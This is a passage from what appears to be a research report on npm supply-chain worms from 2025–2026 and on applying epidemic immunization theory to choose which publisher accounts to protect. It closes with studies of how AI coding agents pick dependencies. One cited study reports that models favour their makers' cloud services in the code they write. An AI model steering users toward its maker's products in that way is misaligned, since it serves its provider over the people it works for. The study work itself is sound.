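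The 03:16 time is from *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025). PostHog was probably a separate starting point, although the paper treats it as the worm's next stop after AsyncAPI. According to ilert's summary of PostHog's own account, attackers first got into PostHog on November 18, six days before the worm appeared. The order in which victims appeared is therefore probably not the order of infection. The evidence that Postman was infected through AsyncAPI is much stronger. Postman said its packages were exposed for about six hours, but according to its own timeline, the last ones were removed almost eleven hours after the build. Four of them had dependents, so under npm's rules only npm could remove them.

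The monitoring company Datadog counted 796 packages reached by the wave, with more than 20 million weekly downloads, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats that count. Datadog also estimated that the worm had exposed data from at least 500 GitHub users in 150 organizations. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), by the cloud-security company Wiz, recorded a new burst of activity on December 1, after the packages had been removed, with over 200 new repositories of stolen data in about 12 hours. Wiz also found that more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked.

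### From March to July 2026

In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and stole developers' tokens. The Daily Perspective's *Blockchain-Backed Worm Spreads Across npm as Supply Chain Attacks Escalate* (2026) reported that a worm called CanisterWorm then infected at least 47 npm packages. On April 29 attackers compromised four packages for SAP's business software. Semgrep, a code-security company, traces the later infection of a client library for the messaging service Intercom to credentials stolen from SAP's build systems.

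The larger wave of May 11 began at TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web pages. The attacker submitted code to the project, and an unsafe workflow ran it, storing a poisoned file in a cache that the release workflow also used. When a maintainer later merged an unrelated change, the release workflow loaded the file, and the attacker published 84 bad versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. Security companies had confirmed the attack by the end of those six minutes, and TanStack shut down its pipelines about 14 minutes later. Detection was slower for some other victims. According to VentureBeat, infected packages from the AI company Mistral stayed available for about three hours.

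Semgrep's final count was 172 packages and 403 versions, close to the 169 packages and 373 versions in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026), and both counts were still changing. Neither count is the number of packages that the worm reached from TanStack, because Semgrep believes the attackers hit the automation company UiPath, with 57 packages, in a parallel operation. Excluding TanStack's 42 packages and UiPath's 57 from Semgrep's count leaves at most 73 that the worm could have reached on its own.

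The worm's source code became public the next day, according to Akamai, so other groups may be behind later waves. On May 19 a single account, *atool*, published 637 malicious versions in 39 minutes. *637 npm Packages Compromised in 39 Minutes* gives the number of versions in its title, but the attack affected 323 packages, which together had about 16 million weekly downloads. The account could publish 547 packages, and nobody had established how the attackers got into it. On July 14, Microsoft (2026) identified another compromise of AsyncAPI, less than eight months after the first.

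### ChainDrop in August 2026

ChainDrop began when attackers used the GitHub account of the developer who maintains *keyv*, a small library for storing data, to change its source code. They let the project's own release workflow publish the change, so the malicious releases had valid provenance. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, reconstructed the events of August 4 from registry and GitHub records. The times below are in UTC.

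The attackers published *keyv* 6.0.0 at 09:35 and had released ten more of the maintainer's packages by 10:28. The first public alarm came at 10:17, although the monitoring feed of StepSecurity, Likhith's company, had flagged releases within minutes. npm began removing packages at 10:39, and *keyv* was back to a safe version by about 11:15. The worm was still infecting other publishers' packages at 13:20.

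The first of those other packages appeared at 09:38, three minutes after *keyv*. Another publisher's system could have installed *keyv* and had its token stolen that quickly, but it is at least as likely that the attackers already held some credentials. If so, part of the apparent spread came from a second starting point.

Published damage counts range from about 400 to more than 2,200. Much of the gap comes from confusing packages with versions, because the worm released many versions of some packages.

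- Likhith counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions.
- Integrity360 gives 452 packages and 2,251 versions.
- Aikido counted at least 868 packages and 1,381 versions.

Aikido counted over 1,300 package versions. The headline of TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* mistakenly calls them packages, although the article's text gives the correct numbers, and other writers repeated the mistake. The Singapore government advisory *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (CSA Singapore, 2026) correctly refers to over 1,300 package versions.

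The remaining disagreement is that Aikido found almost twice as many packages as the other trackers but far fewer versions. If Aikido had counted the same things later, both of its totals would be higher, so the lists must differ in what they include. It is safest to say that ChainDrop infected at least 440 packages, and perhaps twice that.

*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives its install total in the title. Likhith's figures for the maintainer's 11 packages add up to about 515 million downloads a week, or more than two billion a month, so the total describes the account where the attack began, before the worm had spread.

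The download count doesn't measure infections either. At an even rate, *keyv* would have had about 1.5 million downloads in the 100 minutes before it was safe again, many of them for older versions. The compromised version, 6.0.0, was a new major version, so a package that accepted `^5.6.0` would not have picked it up. It went to anyone who requested *keyv* without specifying a version, as agents often do. The compromised versions of the maintainer's other popular packages had bug-fix numbers, which ordinary version ranges accept. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, saw ChainDrop run in only 10 environments, though the team sees only a small part of the internet.

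### Tensorlake in October 2026

A smaller incident came in between. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four npm releases in early September, 111 days after the last one.

On October 8 the worm turned up in the npm package of Tensorlake, which provides isolated environments where AI agents run code. The attack followed the same pattern as ChainDrop. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes changes to the source code under a maintainer's identity the day before, followed by a release with valid provenance from the project's own workflow. This version of the worm avoided most build systems and looked for developers' machines, where it collected browser passwords as well as publishing credentials. Researchers flagged the infected release, 0.5.144, within minutes. It was available for a few hours,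 according to *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026), and neither writer lists any other package that it infected.

Cross also explains why cleanup now takes longer. The malware installs a program that monitors the stolen GitHub token and deletes the user's files if someone revokes it. Responders have to isolate the machine and stop that program before revoking the token, which still works in the meantime.

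### Whether reach would have pointed to the first victims

The record does not support the claim in Semgrep's *Why Do Worms Work* (2026) that the initial compromise is always a high-profile package. The table compares the initially compromised packages by weekly downloads, using NewMaxx's figure for TanStack, Likhith's for *keyv* and Trent's for Tensorlake. For scale, npm served about 84 billion downloads a week in 2024.

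| Wave | Where it started | Weekly downloads | High in a ranking by reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | *rxnt-authentication* | No figure found | Very unlikely |
| November 2025 | AsyncAPI and PostHog | Under 20 million | No |
| March 2026 | Trivy | Not an npm package | Missing from the graph |
| May 11, 2026 | TanStack | 12.7 million for one package | Fairly high, well below the top |
| May 19, 2026 | *atool* account | 16 million for 323 packages | Only if ranked by account |
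| August 2026 | *keyv* | 153.7 million | Yes |
| October 2026 | Tensorlake | 12,000 | No |

Downloads are only a proxy for reach, but a better measure probably wouldn't rank *rxnt-authentication* or Tensorlake much higher. Even *keyv* looks modest by direct dependents alone. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news report, puts that number at 1,703. The maintainer of *keyv* would still have ranked high, because the same account published *flat-cache* and *file-entry-cache*, which the popular code checker ESLint uses.

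Securing only the accounts with the greatest reach would therefore have prevented ChainDrop and perhaps the TanStack attack. The other waves started wherever the attackers found a way in, such as a workflow flaw that had been publicly visible for more than two months.

### Which accounts did most of the spreading

Reach explains how the worm spread better than it explains where the worm started. Wiz recovered about 24,000 files, roughly half of them duplicates, in which the November worm had recorded details of the machines it ran on, including the package that brought it in. Postman's *@postman/tunnel-agent* and AsyncAPI's *@asyncapi/specs* accounted for more than 60% of infections. They were also the first and third most common of the infected packages in Wiz's data on what organizations use. AsyncAPI was a starting point for the worm. Postman was infected through AsyncAPI and then spread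 the worm more than any other source. Securing Postman's publishing token alone would have prevented a large part of the outbreak.

Only 23% of the infected machines belonged to developers. Most of the others were build systems, which run installs around the clock without anyone watching. A list of maintainers to protect would omit these systems, even though the token that mattered most at Postman belonged to an automated account.

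For the other waves, the evidence shows only which accounts published the most infected packages. In September 2025, the limit of 20 packages per token meant that infecting 187 packages took at least ten tokens. On May 19, one account published all the infected packages. In ChainDrop, 433 packages belonged to publishers other than the *keyv* maintainer. The software company ServiceTitan had 141 of them, and *@onereach* and *@or-sdk*, two groups of packages that the worm infected in the same minute, had another 152. Together these make up 68% of the 433.

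Those publishers may still have passed the worm to very few others. Likhith describes the largest groups as design components and toolkits for business software, which outsiders have less reason to install. An account with 141 packages that only its own company uses adds 141 to the count of infected packages but might not spread the worm any further, while an account with one popular testing tool could spread it to dozens of new victims.

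### The missing reproduction number

There appears to be no published estimate of the reproduction number for any of these waves. It can't be estimated from package counts, because a single account can add hundreds of packages.

The number of compromised accounts doesn't show how fast a worm spread. Suppose an outbreak starts with one account and ends with 15. Each of the other 14 caught the worm from another account, so on average each account infected 14/15, or 0.93, others. The average is the same whether the first account infected all 14 or each account infected the next in a chain. A finished outbreak with one starting point always gives an average just below 1, however fast it was growing before npm intervened.

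A useful estimate would need a record of who infected whom in the first hours, before the removals began. It would also need to separate the worm's own spread from accounts the attackers entered directly, as they seem to have done at PostHog and UiPath. Postman's report provides one link in such a record. Wiz's 24,000 files come closest to a full record because they name the package behind each infection, but Wiz published only totals. These show new infections falling sharply on November 24 as PostHog, Postman and npm took packages down, but not how much of the fall was due to the removals and how much to the worm running out of usable tokens.

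## What immunization theory recommends and where it applies

Researchers developed the mathematics of epidemics for diseases and early computer viruses. It can also show which npm publishing accounts matter most to the spread of a worm, even though nobody has measured how fast npm's worms spread between accounts. Its best-known result is that protecting a few well-chosen nodes can achieve more than protecting most of a network at random. Package registries meet only some of the assumptions behind that result.

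### A model of spread

Immunization theory usually starts from the susceptible-infected-removed (SIR) model. A susceptible node can catch the infection, an infected node can pass it on, and a removed node can do neither. A publishing account is susceptible until a worm steals its credentials, infected until its owner revokes them and cleans the machine, and removed after that.

In *Models and Algorithms for Network Immunization*, Giakkoupis, Gionis and colleagues use a simple version of SIR. Each newly infected node gets one chance to infect each of its neighbors, and each link has its own probability of transmitting the infection. Because each link gets only one try, a researcher can randomly decide in advance which links will fail and delete them. The outbreak is then every node the starting node can still reach. Repeating this many times gives the average outbreak size.

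The probability of success depends on time. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, give it as

q = 1 − e^(−*rτ*)

where *r* is the rate at which infection crosses the link and *τ* is how long the infected node stays infectious. For a registry, *τ* is roughly the time that a bad release stays available. If Ben's build system installs Ana's package about once a day, at random moments, it will pick up a bad release that is available for one hour about 4% of the time. At six hours the figure is 22%, and at a full day it is 63%. The worm then still needs to find a usable credential on the machine.

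Now let R be the reproduction number while almost everyone is still susceptible. If a random share *g* of the nodes is immune, that share of the attempts fails and R shrinks to R × (1 − *g*). The outbreak dies out once this falls below 1, which happens when

*g* > 1 − 1/R

Cohen and colleagues say that 95% of a population must be immune to stop measles, which corresponds to an R of 20.

### Why protecting random nodes fails

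That rule works when nodes are much alike. In 2002, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, worked out what happens when a few nodes have far more links than the rest. In their model, nodes that recover can catch the infection again. This suits Ana, who in the earlier example cleaned her laptop and then reinstalled the bad release. An infection persists if its spreading rate *λ* is above the threshold

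*λ*c = ⟨*k*⟩ / ⟨*k*²⟩

Here *λ* is the rate at which an infected node infects each neighbor, divided by the rate at which it recovers. *k* is a node's number of links, and angle brackets mean an average over all nodes.

The square appears because a node with 100 links is 100 times as likely to catch the infection as a node with one link, and once infected it has 100 times as many neighbors to pass it to.

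Two networks can both average about four links per node and have very different epidemic thresholds. If every node has four links, the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. If 99% of the nodes have three links and 1% have 100, the average is 3.97, but the average of the squared link counts is 108.9, so the threshold is only 0.036. An infection with a spreading rate of 0.1 dies out in the first network and persists in the second.

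With random protection, the share of nodes that must be immune is

*g*c = 1 − *λ*c / *λ*

which is the same rule as before, since *λ*/*λ*c plays the part of R. In the uneven network it comes to 64%. The largest nodes drive this number up. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with *k* links falls off as a power of *k*, and for the powers common in real networks ⟨*k*²⟩ keeps growing as the network does. The threshold then shrinks toward zero and the share that needs protection rises toward 100%. Any real network is finite, so some threshold always exists, but it may be far too low to be useful.

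Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also ran simulations with a spreading rate of 0.25. In a network without hubs (nodes with very many links), protecting about 38.5% of the nodes at random ended the infection. In a scale-free network, random protection ended it only when it covered every node. On a 6,313-node map of the real internet, immunizing a random quarter of the nodes reduced the number infected by less than half.

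### Protecting the most connected nodes

The same researchers then protected the nodes with the most links first. In the scale-free network, immunizing about 16% of the nodes was enough. Their approximate formula for this case gives only 7% with the same settings, so it is best read as showing a trend. In the network without hubs, targeted immunization did no better than random choice, because no node had far more links than the others.

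Ranking nodes requires a map of the network, which health authorities rarely have. In 2003 Cohen and colleagues proposed acquaintance immunization, which needs no map. They pick nodes at random, ask each to name a random contact, and protect that contact. Well-connected nodes are contacts of many others, so they are named often. In the uneven network above, hubs make up 1% of the nodes but hold 25% of the link ends, so about one in four of the contacts named is a hub. With 1,000 nodes, asking 100 of them would find about nine of the ten hubs and protect about 80 nodes in all. Finding nine hubs by random choice would mean protecting about 900 nodes.

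Cohen and colleagues calculated that protecting random neighbors of randomly chosen nodes stops an epidemic in a scale-free network once about 25% of nodes are protected, against nearly 100% when nodes are protected at random. Protecting only nodes picked as the neighbor of at least two others lowers the share further. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) tests a variant that picks a neighbor with more links than the chosen node, or with more than some fixed number. On three real social networks and a model network, this came close to the result of ranking every node by its number of links.

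### An example with 1,000 accounts

The numbers are easier to follow for publishing accounts. Suppose a registry has 1,000 accounts, all equally exposed, meaning that a worm is as likely to land on any one as on any other. Ten of them publish popular packages and would each infect 200 others. The remaining 990 would each infect 0.5 on average. The reproduction number is

R = (10 × 200 + 990 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 2.495

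Each of the ten popular accounts contributes 0.2 to that number, and all 990 others together contribute 0.495.

| Accounts hardened | How effective the protection is | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.495 |
| 600 at random | Complete | 0.998 on average |
| 8 of the 10 popular ones | Complete | 0.895 |
| All 10 popular ones | 50% | 1.495 |
| All 10 popular ones | 75% | 0.995 |
| All 10 popular ones | 90% | 0.695 |
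| All 10 popular ones | Complete | 0.495 |

The 600 comes from the rule above, since 1 − 1/2.495 is 0.599. Choosing 600 accounts at random is also unreliable. On average the choice will include six of the popular accounts, but more than a third of the time it will include five or fewer, and then the number stays above 1.

Protecting the ten accounts works even if the protection is only about 75% effective, and two weaker measures can together reach that level. If one halves the chance that a worm takes over a popular account, and another halves the number of accounts that a bad release from that account infects, a quarter of the original spread remains.

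Getting R just below 1 is a poor target, though, because the average outbreak size rises steeply as R approaches 1. While most accounts are still susceptible, an outbreak that starts at a random account infects 1/(1 − R) accounts in total, on average, which is about two at R = 0.495 and about three at R = 0.695.

A registry can also lower R without hardening any account, by removing bad releases sooner. When bad releases stay available only briefly, the chance that a link passes one on is roughly proportional to how long it is available. Cutting that time by 60% would therefore lower R about as much here as protecting 600 random accounts.

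### Choosing a group of nodes

A ranking scores each node separately, but the top-ranked nodes are not always the best group to protect. Giakkoupis and colleagues give the example of a chain, where every node except the two at the ends has two links. These nodes tie in a ranking by number of links, but protecting the middle one is best because it cuts the chain in half.

The general version of this problem is network dismantling, which means finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks the network into pieces too small for an outbreak to get far. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast on every large network. One difficulty is that the value of removing a node depends on which others have already been removed. In *Network dismantling*, Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016) concluded that a good set works as a group and cannot be assembled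 by picking individually strong nodes.

One way to break up a network is to first remove nodes until no loops remain, because a network without loops, called a tree, is easy to cut apart. The method then cuts the remaining trees and puts some nodes back where it has removed more than necessary. On a Twitter network of 532,000 nodes, it left no piece larger than 1,000 nodes after removing 3.4% of the network's nodes. Another method, collective influence, had to remove 5.6%. The same research also found very many sets of nodes to remove that were almost the same size, in which other nodes could replace any of the less connected ones. That would help a funder whose first choice of maintainer declined.

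Collective influence scores a node by its own links and those of the nodes a set distance away:

CI(*i*) = (*k*ᵢ − 1) × Σ (*k*ⱼ − 1)

The sum covers every node *j* exactly *ℓ* steps from *i*. With *ℓ* = 1, a node with ten neighbors that have 50 links each scores 9 × 490, or 4,410. A node with 60 neighbors that have two links each scores 59 × 60, or 3,540. The node with fewer links ranks higher because its neighbors are hubs.

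Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling*, compared ten methods on artificial networks of 100 to 800 nodes with about eight links per node. They removed nodes in the order each method gave until the largest connected piece held 1% of the network. The table gives the share of nodes each method removed from the 800-node networks.

| Method | Scale-free network | Random network | Small-world network |
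|---|---|---|---|
| Collective influence (*ℓ* = 1) | 37.9% | 55.1% | 60.3% |
| Generalized network dismantling | 39.6% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| PageRank | 44.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| Number of links | 47.6% | 76.5% | 83.5% |
| Betweenness | 49.7% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Eigenvector centrality | 81.0% | 85.7% | 91.8% |
| Random order | 93.1% | 91.7% | 89.1% |

Random and small-world networks both lack hubs, but the nodes in small-world networks form tight clusters. Generalized network dismantling repeatedly splits the network at its weakest point, and eigenvector centrality favors nodes in the densest part. Collective influence was the most consistent method and among the fastest. Some of its lead may come from updating its scores as nodes disappear, since the researchers calculated the simpler scores only once.

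Hu and colleagues also write that betweenness does worse than counting links on random networks, but their figures show it doing better. Betweenness still trails PageRank and collective influence on all three kinds of network. It did well in He and colleagues' npm simulation, but at a different task, blocking bad updates.

The benchmark is a weak guide to spending on registries. Its networks are tiny, their links have no direction, and it leaves out newer methods that learn from examples. No budget will harden 38% of npm. The shares of nodes to harden are that large because the test assumes that infection crosses every link, and a worm that crosses only some links is easier to stop.

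The choice of method may matter less than the table suggests. *Embedding-aided network dismantling* (Osat, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) tested many methods on 50 real networks, then dropped from each method's list every node that didn't need to be removed. After this cleanup, nearly all the methods needed about the same number of nodes, and only random choice remained clearly worse. A team with a simple list of candidates can do the same by checking, for each one, what would still be exposed if it were left out.

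### Where package registries fit

The theory fits worms better than it fits one-time malicious releases.

| Result | One-time malicious release | Package worm |
|---|---|---|
| Spread dies out when R is below 1 | No, there is no threshold | Yes, between accounts |
| Random protection achieves little | Yes | Yes, if the popular accounts are also exposed |
| Protect the most connected nodes | Yes, using reach | Only those that both catch and spread |
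| Asking for acquaintances finds the hubs | Yes, but registry data already shows them | Yes, including links that no registry records |
| The best group differs from the top of a ranking | Only for stopping a bad release on its way | Yes |

The kind of attack isn't always obvious. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of npm malware advisories, treats an attack as a wave if at least three packages turn malicious within 72 hours of one another. By that rule, the theft of the *atool* account in May 2026 was a wave, but it counts as a single infection when calculating R because every package belonged to one account.

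### One-time malicious releases

The threshold is irrelevant to a one-time malicious release, which follows the dependency links once and stops. Giakkoupis and colleagues give a general form of the threshold that shows why. They represent the network as a grid with a 1 wherever a link exists and a 0 elsewhere. The grid's largest eigenvalue is, over the long run, the factor by which the number of routes grows with each extra step. The larger it is, the more slowly an infection must spread to die out. If no package depends on itself through others, every route ends, the largest eigenvalue is zero, and no infection can keep itself going. The six-package example has no such loops, yet a poisoned *strings* would still reach four of the other five packages.

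Research on dismantling ignores the direction of links, so different loops matter there. *server*, *router*, *strings* and *logger* form such a loop, so a package graph isn't a tree and is harder to break up than one. But breaking it up is the wrong goal, because packages in the same connected piece can't always harm each other. *router* and *dates* are in the same piece, for example, and neither can harm the other.

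Hafner, Mur and Bernard (2021), in *Node package manager's dependency network robustness*, tested both kinds of damage on a real graph of 782,332 npm packages. When they let failures spread to dependents, the failure of the most depended-on package affected 29.7% of the graph. Failures in the top 12 affected 60%, and failures in about the top 130 affected 80%. Failures in a random tenth of all packages, more than 78,000, affected 69%. When they deleted packages without letting the failure spread, removing the most depended-on tenth left only 3.8% of the graph in its largest connected piece. The second result isn't useful to attackers, but the first confirms that a few packages account for most of the possible damage.

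Hafner and colleagues also found that the average share of npm that depended on its 100 most important packages had been falling since 2015, but the registry grew so fast that the number of dependents could still have risen.

*Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network (2025)* studies how far the effects of removing central packages would spread in Java's main registry, using a graph of 1.3 million nodes and 20.9 million links. Java projects mostly require exact versions, as He and colleagues point out, so those projects would not automatically pick up malicious new releases. A removal test there therefore describes deleted packages and old flaws better than it describes malicious new releases.

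With no threshold to reach, each hardened package simply takes away its own part of the expected damage:

expected damage = Σ *c*(*p*) × *n*(*p*)

where *c*(*p*) is the chance that someone publishes a malicious version of package *p*, and *n*(*p*) is its reach plus one. Hardening *p* lowers its own term and no other. If protection costs the same everywhere and works equally well, the best ten packages are the ten with the largest products, and sorting a list is enough to find them. The hard mathematics of dismantling is unnecessary.

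That changes when the protection stops a bad release from being passed on, as pinning and reviewing updates do, because how much one maintainer's care helps then depends on which others take care. He and colleagues note that choosing the best set of packages to protect this way is NP-hard. In their simulation of npm, 20 well-chosen packages that reviewed updates and passed complete pinned versions on to their users cut the average damage by 51%, two-thirds of the reduction achieved with 100 packages. Under npm's existing rules, 20 packages cut it by only 12%. The researchers got similar results when they simulated attackers who pick maintained packages at random or packages with very few maintainers.

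### Package worms

Worms do have a threshold, because the network of accounts contains loops. But its links have a direction, which separates the two roles that *k*² combined. An account's chance of catching a worm depends on how many accounts it installs from, and the number it infects depends on how many install from it. Only accounts that both catch a worm and pass it on keep it going.

The 1,000-account example assumed equal exposure. Without that assumption, the reproduction number weights each account by its exposure *x*:

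R = Σ (*x*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ) / Σ *x*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the number of accounts that account *i* would infect. If the ten popular accounts are a tenth as exposed as the others, R is 0.70 and the worm dies out without anyone hardening anything. If they are twice as exposed, R is 4.45. The whole case for targeting those ten as a way to stop a worm depends on a quantity that nobody has measured.

Hafner and colleagues found that most of the 50 top-ranked npm packages have two dependencies or fewer, which suggests low exposure. But a maintainer of a small library may be as exposed as anyone else, because maintainers also install development dependencies. In He and colleagues' sample of popular npm packages with at least one dependency, the median package brings in 11 transitive dependencies for its users. The median is 252 when development dependencies are included.

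Low exposure also doesn't protect an account from an attacker who breaks in directly. A worm can start at a popular account that never catches it from others, and it would then infect 200 accounts in the first step, whatever the value of R.

The three maintainers from the earlier example show how much the loops matter. Ana can infect Ben and Dana, Ben can infect Dana, and Dana can infect Ana, each with a probability of 30%. The network's reproduction number, which is its largest eigenvalue, is about 0.40. Hardening Ben lowers it to 0.30, because Ana and Dana can still infect each other. Hardening either Ana or Dana lowers it to zero. A ranking by reach would put Dana last because her package has a reach of zero, yet hardening her account stops a worm from circulating just as well as hardening Ana's.

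Acquaintance immunization could help find links like Dana's to Ana, which registry data would not reveal. A registry or foundation could ask randomly chosen maintainers to name one package or tool they install on the machine they publish from, and then harden its publisher. This question follows links in the right direction, from the person at risk to the source of the risk. In the variant by Gallos and colleagues, the maintainer would name something more widely used than their own work. Nobody appears to have tried this on a registry.

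Immunization models usually treat a protected node as fully immune, but account security gives only partial protection. *A Difference Without a Distinction* reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, ten on npm and two on PyPI. In six of them the attacker had only a publishing token, and in the other six the attacker had the maintainer's registry account. If these two routes are equally common, a measure that stops only one of them is at most 50% effective. In the 1,000-account example, that at best leaves R at 1.495, which is still enough for a worm to grow. Twelve attacks are too few to estimate the percentage precisely, but they suggest that blocking one route is unlikely to be enough.

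Packages with several publishers are harder to protect. If five accounts can release a package and each is equally likely to be compromised, hardening one removes a fifth of the risk. Tsakpinis and colleagues linked their 730 priority packages on PyPI to 12,255 people. Even if many of them cannot publish, a plan to harden 730 packages can involve many more than 730 accounts.

Attackers can also choose where to start, so Giakkoupis and colleagues distinguish between an adversary who starts at random and one who knows which nodes are immune and picks the worst of the others. In the 1,000-account example, completely hardening eight of the ten popular accounts brings R below 1, which is enough against a random start. An attacker who looks for the two that remain still infects 200 accounts at once. With all ten hardened, the best remaining starting point leads to about two infected accounts. Against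 attackers who choose their starting point, a defender should therefore harden every account that could cause a large outbreak, even after R has fallen below 1.

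## How automated agent installs change the graph and the speed of spread

An account can cause a large outbreak only if many others install what it publishes, and agents now start some of those installs. They may pick different packages and versions than people would, and they work at any hour. Some agents also write code for the top-ranked packages. The evidence on these changes is uneven, and some of it concerns models that have since been replaced.

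### Which packages agents choose

If agents all use the same few libraries, attackers gain more from hijacking those libraries. Early experiments suggested that agents do use the same few. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library without saying which. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across the tasks, but the reference solutions use only 34, so the low counts are weaker evidence of concentration than they seem.

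Their results for single libraries are stronger evidence. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. The researchers also asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for a database project, and every model used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99 of its answers.

*How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The median third-party library that the models imported had 6,962 GitHub stars and was about eight years old.

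Agents' library choices look more varied in real repositories. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by five coding agents and found that the new code imported 3,988 external libraries. But an agent editing an existing project mostly imports what the project already uses, so much of this variety reflects earlier choices by people. A few libraries still dominated. React, for example, appeared in 1,013 of the 2,847 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests that imported an external library.

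Newly added dependencies are a better test, because the agent chooses them. Twist and Zhang found them in only 1.3% of pull requests, with 2,128 additions in total. That count is probably far too low. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, used the same collection of pull requests and found 53,277 dependency changes by agents, of which 45%, or about 24,000, were additions. Their study covered seven ecosystems and Twist and Zhang's covered four languages, but that difference can hardly explain an elevenfold gap. Twist and Zhang found only nine pull requests that added a dependency among 7,480 in TypeScript and JavaScript, so their software may have missed most changes to npm's dependency lists.

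Different agents also build different dependency graphs for the same job. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) gave three agents the same 50 programming tasks in four languages, and the packages that two agents declared overlapped by as little as 7%. Both findings can hold if agents agree on a few well-known libraries and differ on the rest. A ranking by reach would then still be useful at the top but harder to predict in the middle.

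A new model can also move many projects to a different package at once. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* records what Claude Code added to four new projects when the prompts named no tool. To manage the data behind a web page, three older Claude models had picked the Zustand library in 65% of cases, while Claude Fable 5 picked TanStack Query in 16 of 30. TanStack Query belongs to the family of libraries where the worm of May 2026 began. The sample is small, but anyone ranking packages by last year's downloads would notice such a shift late.

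Models also tend to favor their makers' products. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 scenarios in which several cloud companies offer a comparable service, such as file storage. They measured how often a model used services from its own maker or a close partner, and subtracted how often three unaffiliated models used the same services. The largest gap was 18.8 percentage points when models answered a single prompt and 39.2 points when they worked as agents on ten-file projects. All seven affiliated models tested as agents had a positive gap.

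The models also tended to repeat their first choice. In the strongest case, Gemini 2.5 Flash, files for unrelated tasks used Google's services 90.3% of the time after the first file had used them. A company whose agents all run on one maker's models should check how much of its code depends on that maker's client libraries, since one publisher controls them.

### Code that agents write themselves

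Agents now write many small features instead of importing a package. When Amplifying ran the same prompts on five Claude models, custom code rose from 11% of picks with Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Fable 5. For caching (storing results for reuse), it rose from none to 57%. OpenAI's Codex also often writes custom code. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared the two agents in 12 categories. They had the same top choice in seven, and in six of those it was custom code.

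When an agent replaces a package with its own code, it removes a link from the graph and an account that a thief could use. In the six-package example, if an agent had written the few lines that *router* and *logger* need from *strings*, nobody installing *server* would have to trust Ana. But if the copied lines have a flaw, no maintainer ships a fix, so each project has to find and repair its own copy.

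The effect on total reach is probably smaller than these percentages suggest. Amplifying's picks include hosted services such as payment processing, so a fifth of picks is not a fifth of dependencies. Agents also can't avoid the packages that their other dependencies require by writing their own code. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, built ten tasks around the ten most downloaded npm packages and ran each three times. Claude Opus 5.5 added the expected package in 9 of the 30 runs. Many of npm's most downloaded packages are small helpers that people seldom choose directly. They reach projects through larger frameworks, even when an agent picks the framework.

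A company may be able to influence whether an agent installs a library or writes the code itself. Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, plan to test whether a project file that tells the agent to prefer or avoid libraries changes that choice. They have published only the plan so far.

### Old versions and new ones

Singla and colleagues compared the dependency versions that agents and people choose, as groundwork for the benchmark DepDec-Bench. They collected 117,062 dependency changes from pull requests and checked whether each added or updated version had a publicly known vulnerability on the day of the pull request.

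| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable when chosen | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| Fixed version already available, among those | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Fix needs a new major version, among those | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Changes that introduced one | 924 | 659 |

Agents introduced 98 more vulnerable versions than they removed, while people removed 1,316 more than they introduced. The comparison favors people, though, because the human set probably contains many bulk updates meant to fix old versions. Human pull requests changed almost ten dependencies each on average, compared with fewer than two for agents. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the two groups were doing the same kind of work. The 2.46% figure, which describes agents from 2025, is more reliable than the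 comparison with people.

When an agent declares an old package version, the cause is often that the model recalled the version number from its training data, which ends at some date, instead of looking it up. Sharma and colleagues measured stale declarations in late 2026 with 60 tasks in six ecosystems, counting a version as stale if the agent's declaration would not fetch the latest release. Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of 146 runs (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

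Those averages combine ecosystems with very different results. For each model, all 30 runs involving GitHub Actions (reusable steps for build workflows) declared stale versions, because no install command looks up the latest release of an action. Without those runs, the shares fall to 10% and 22%, and on npm and PyPI neither model declared a stale version in any of 61 runs. There the agents used commands such as `npm install`, which fetch the newest release, or wrote version ranges that accept it.

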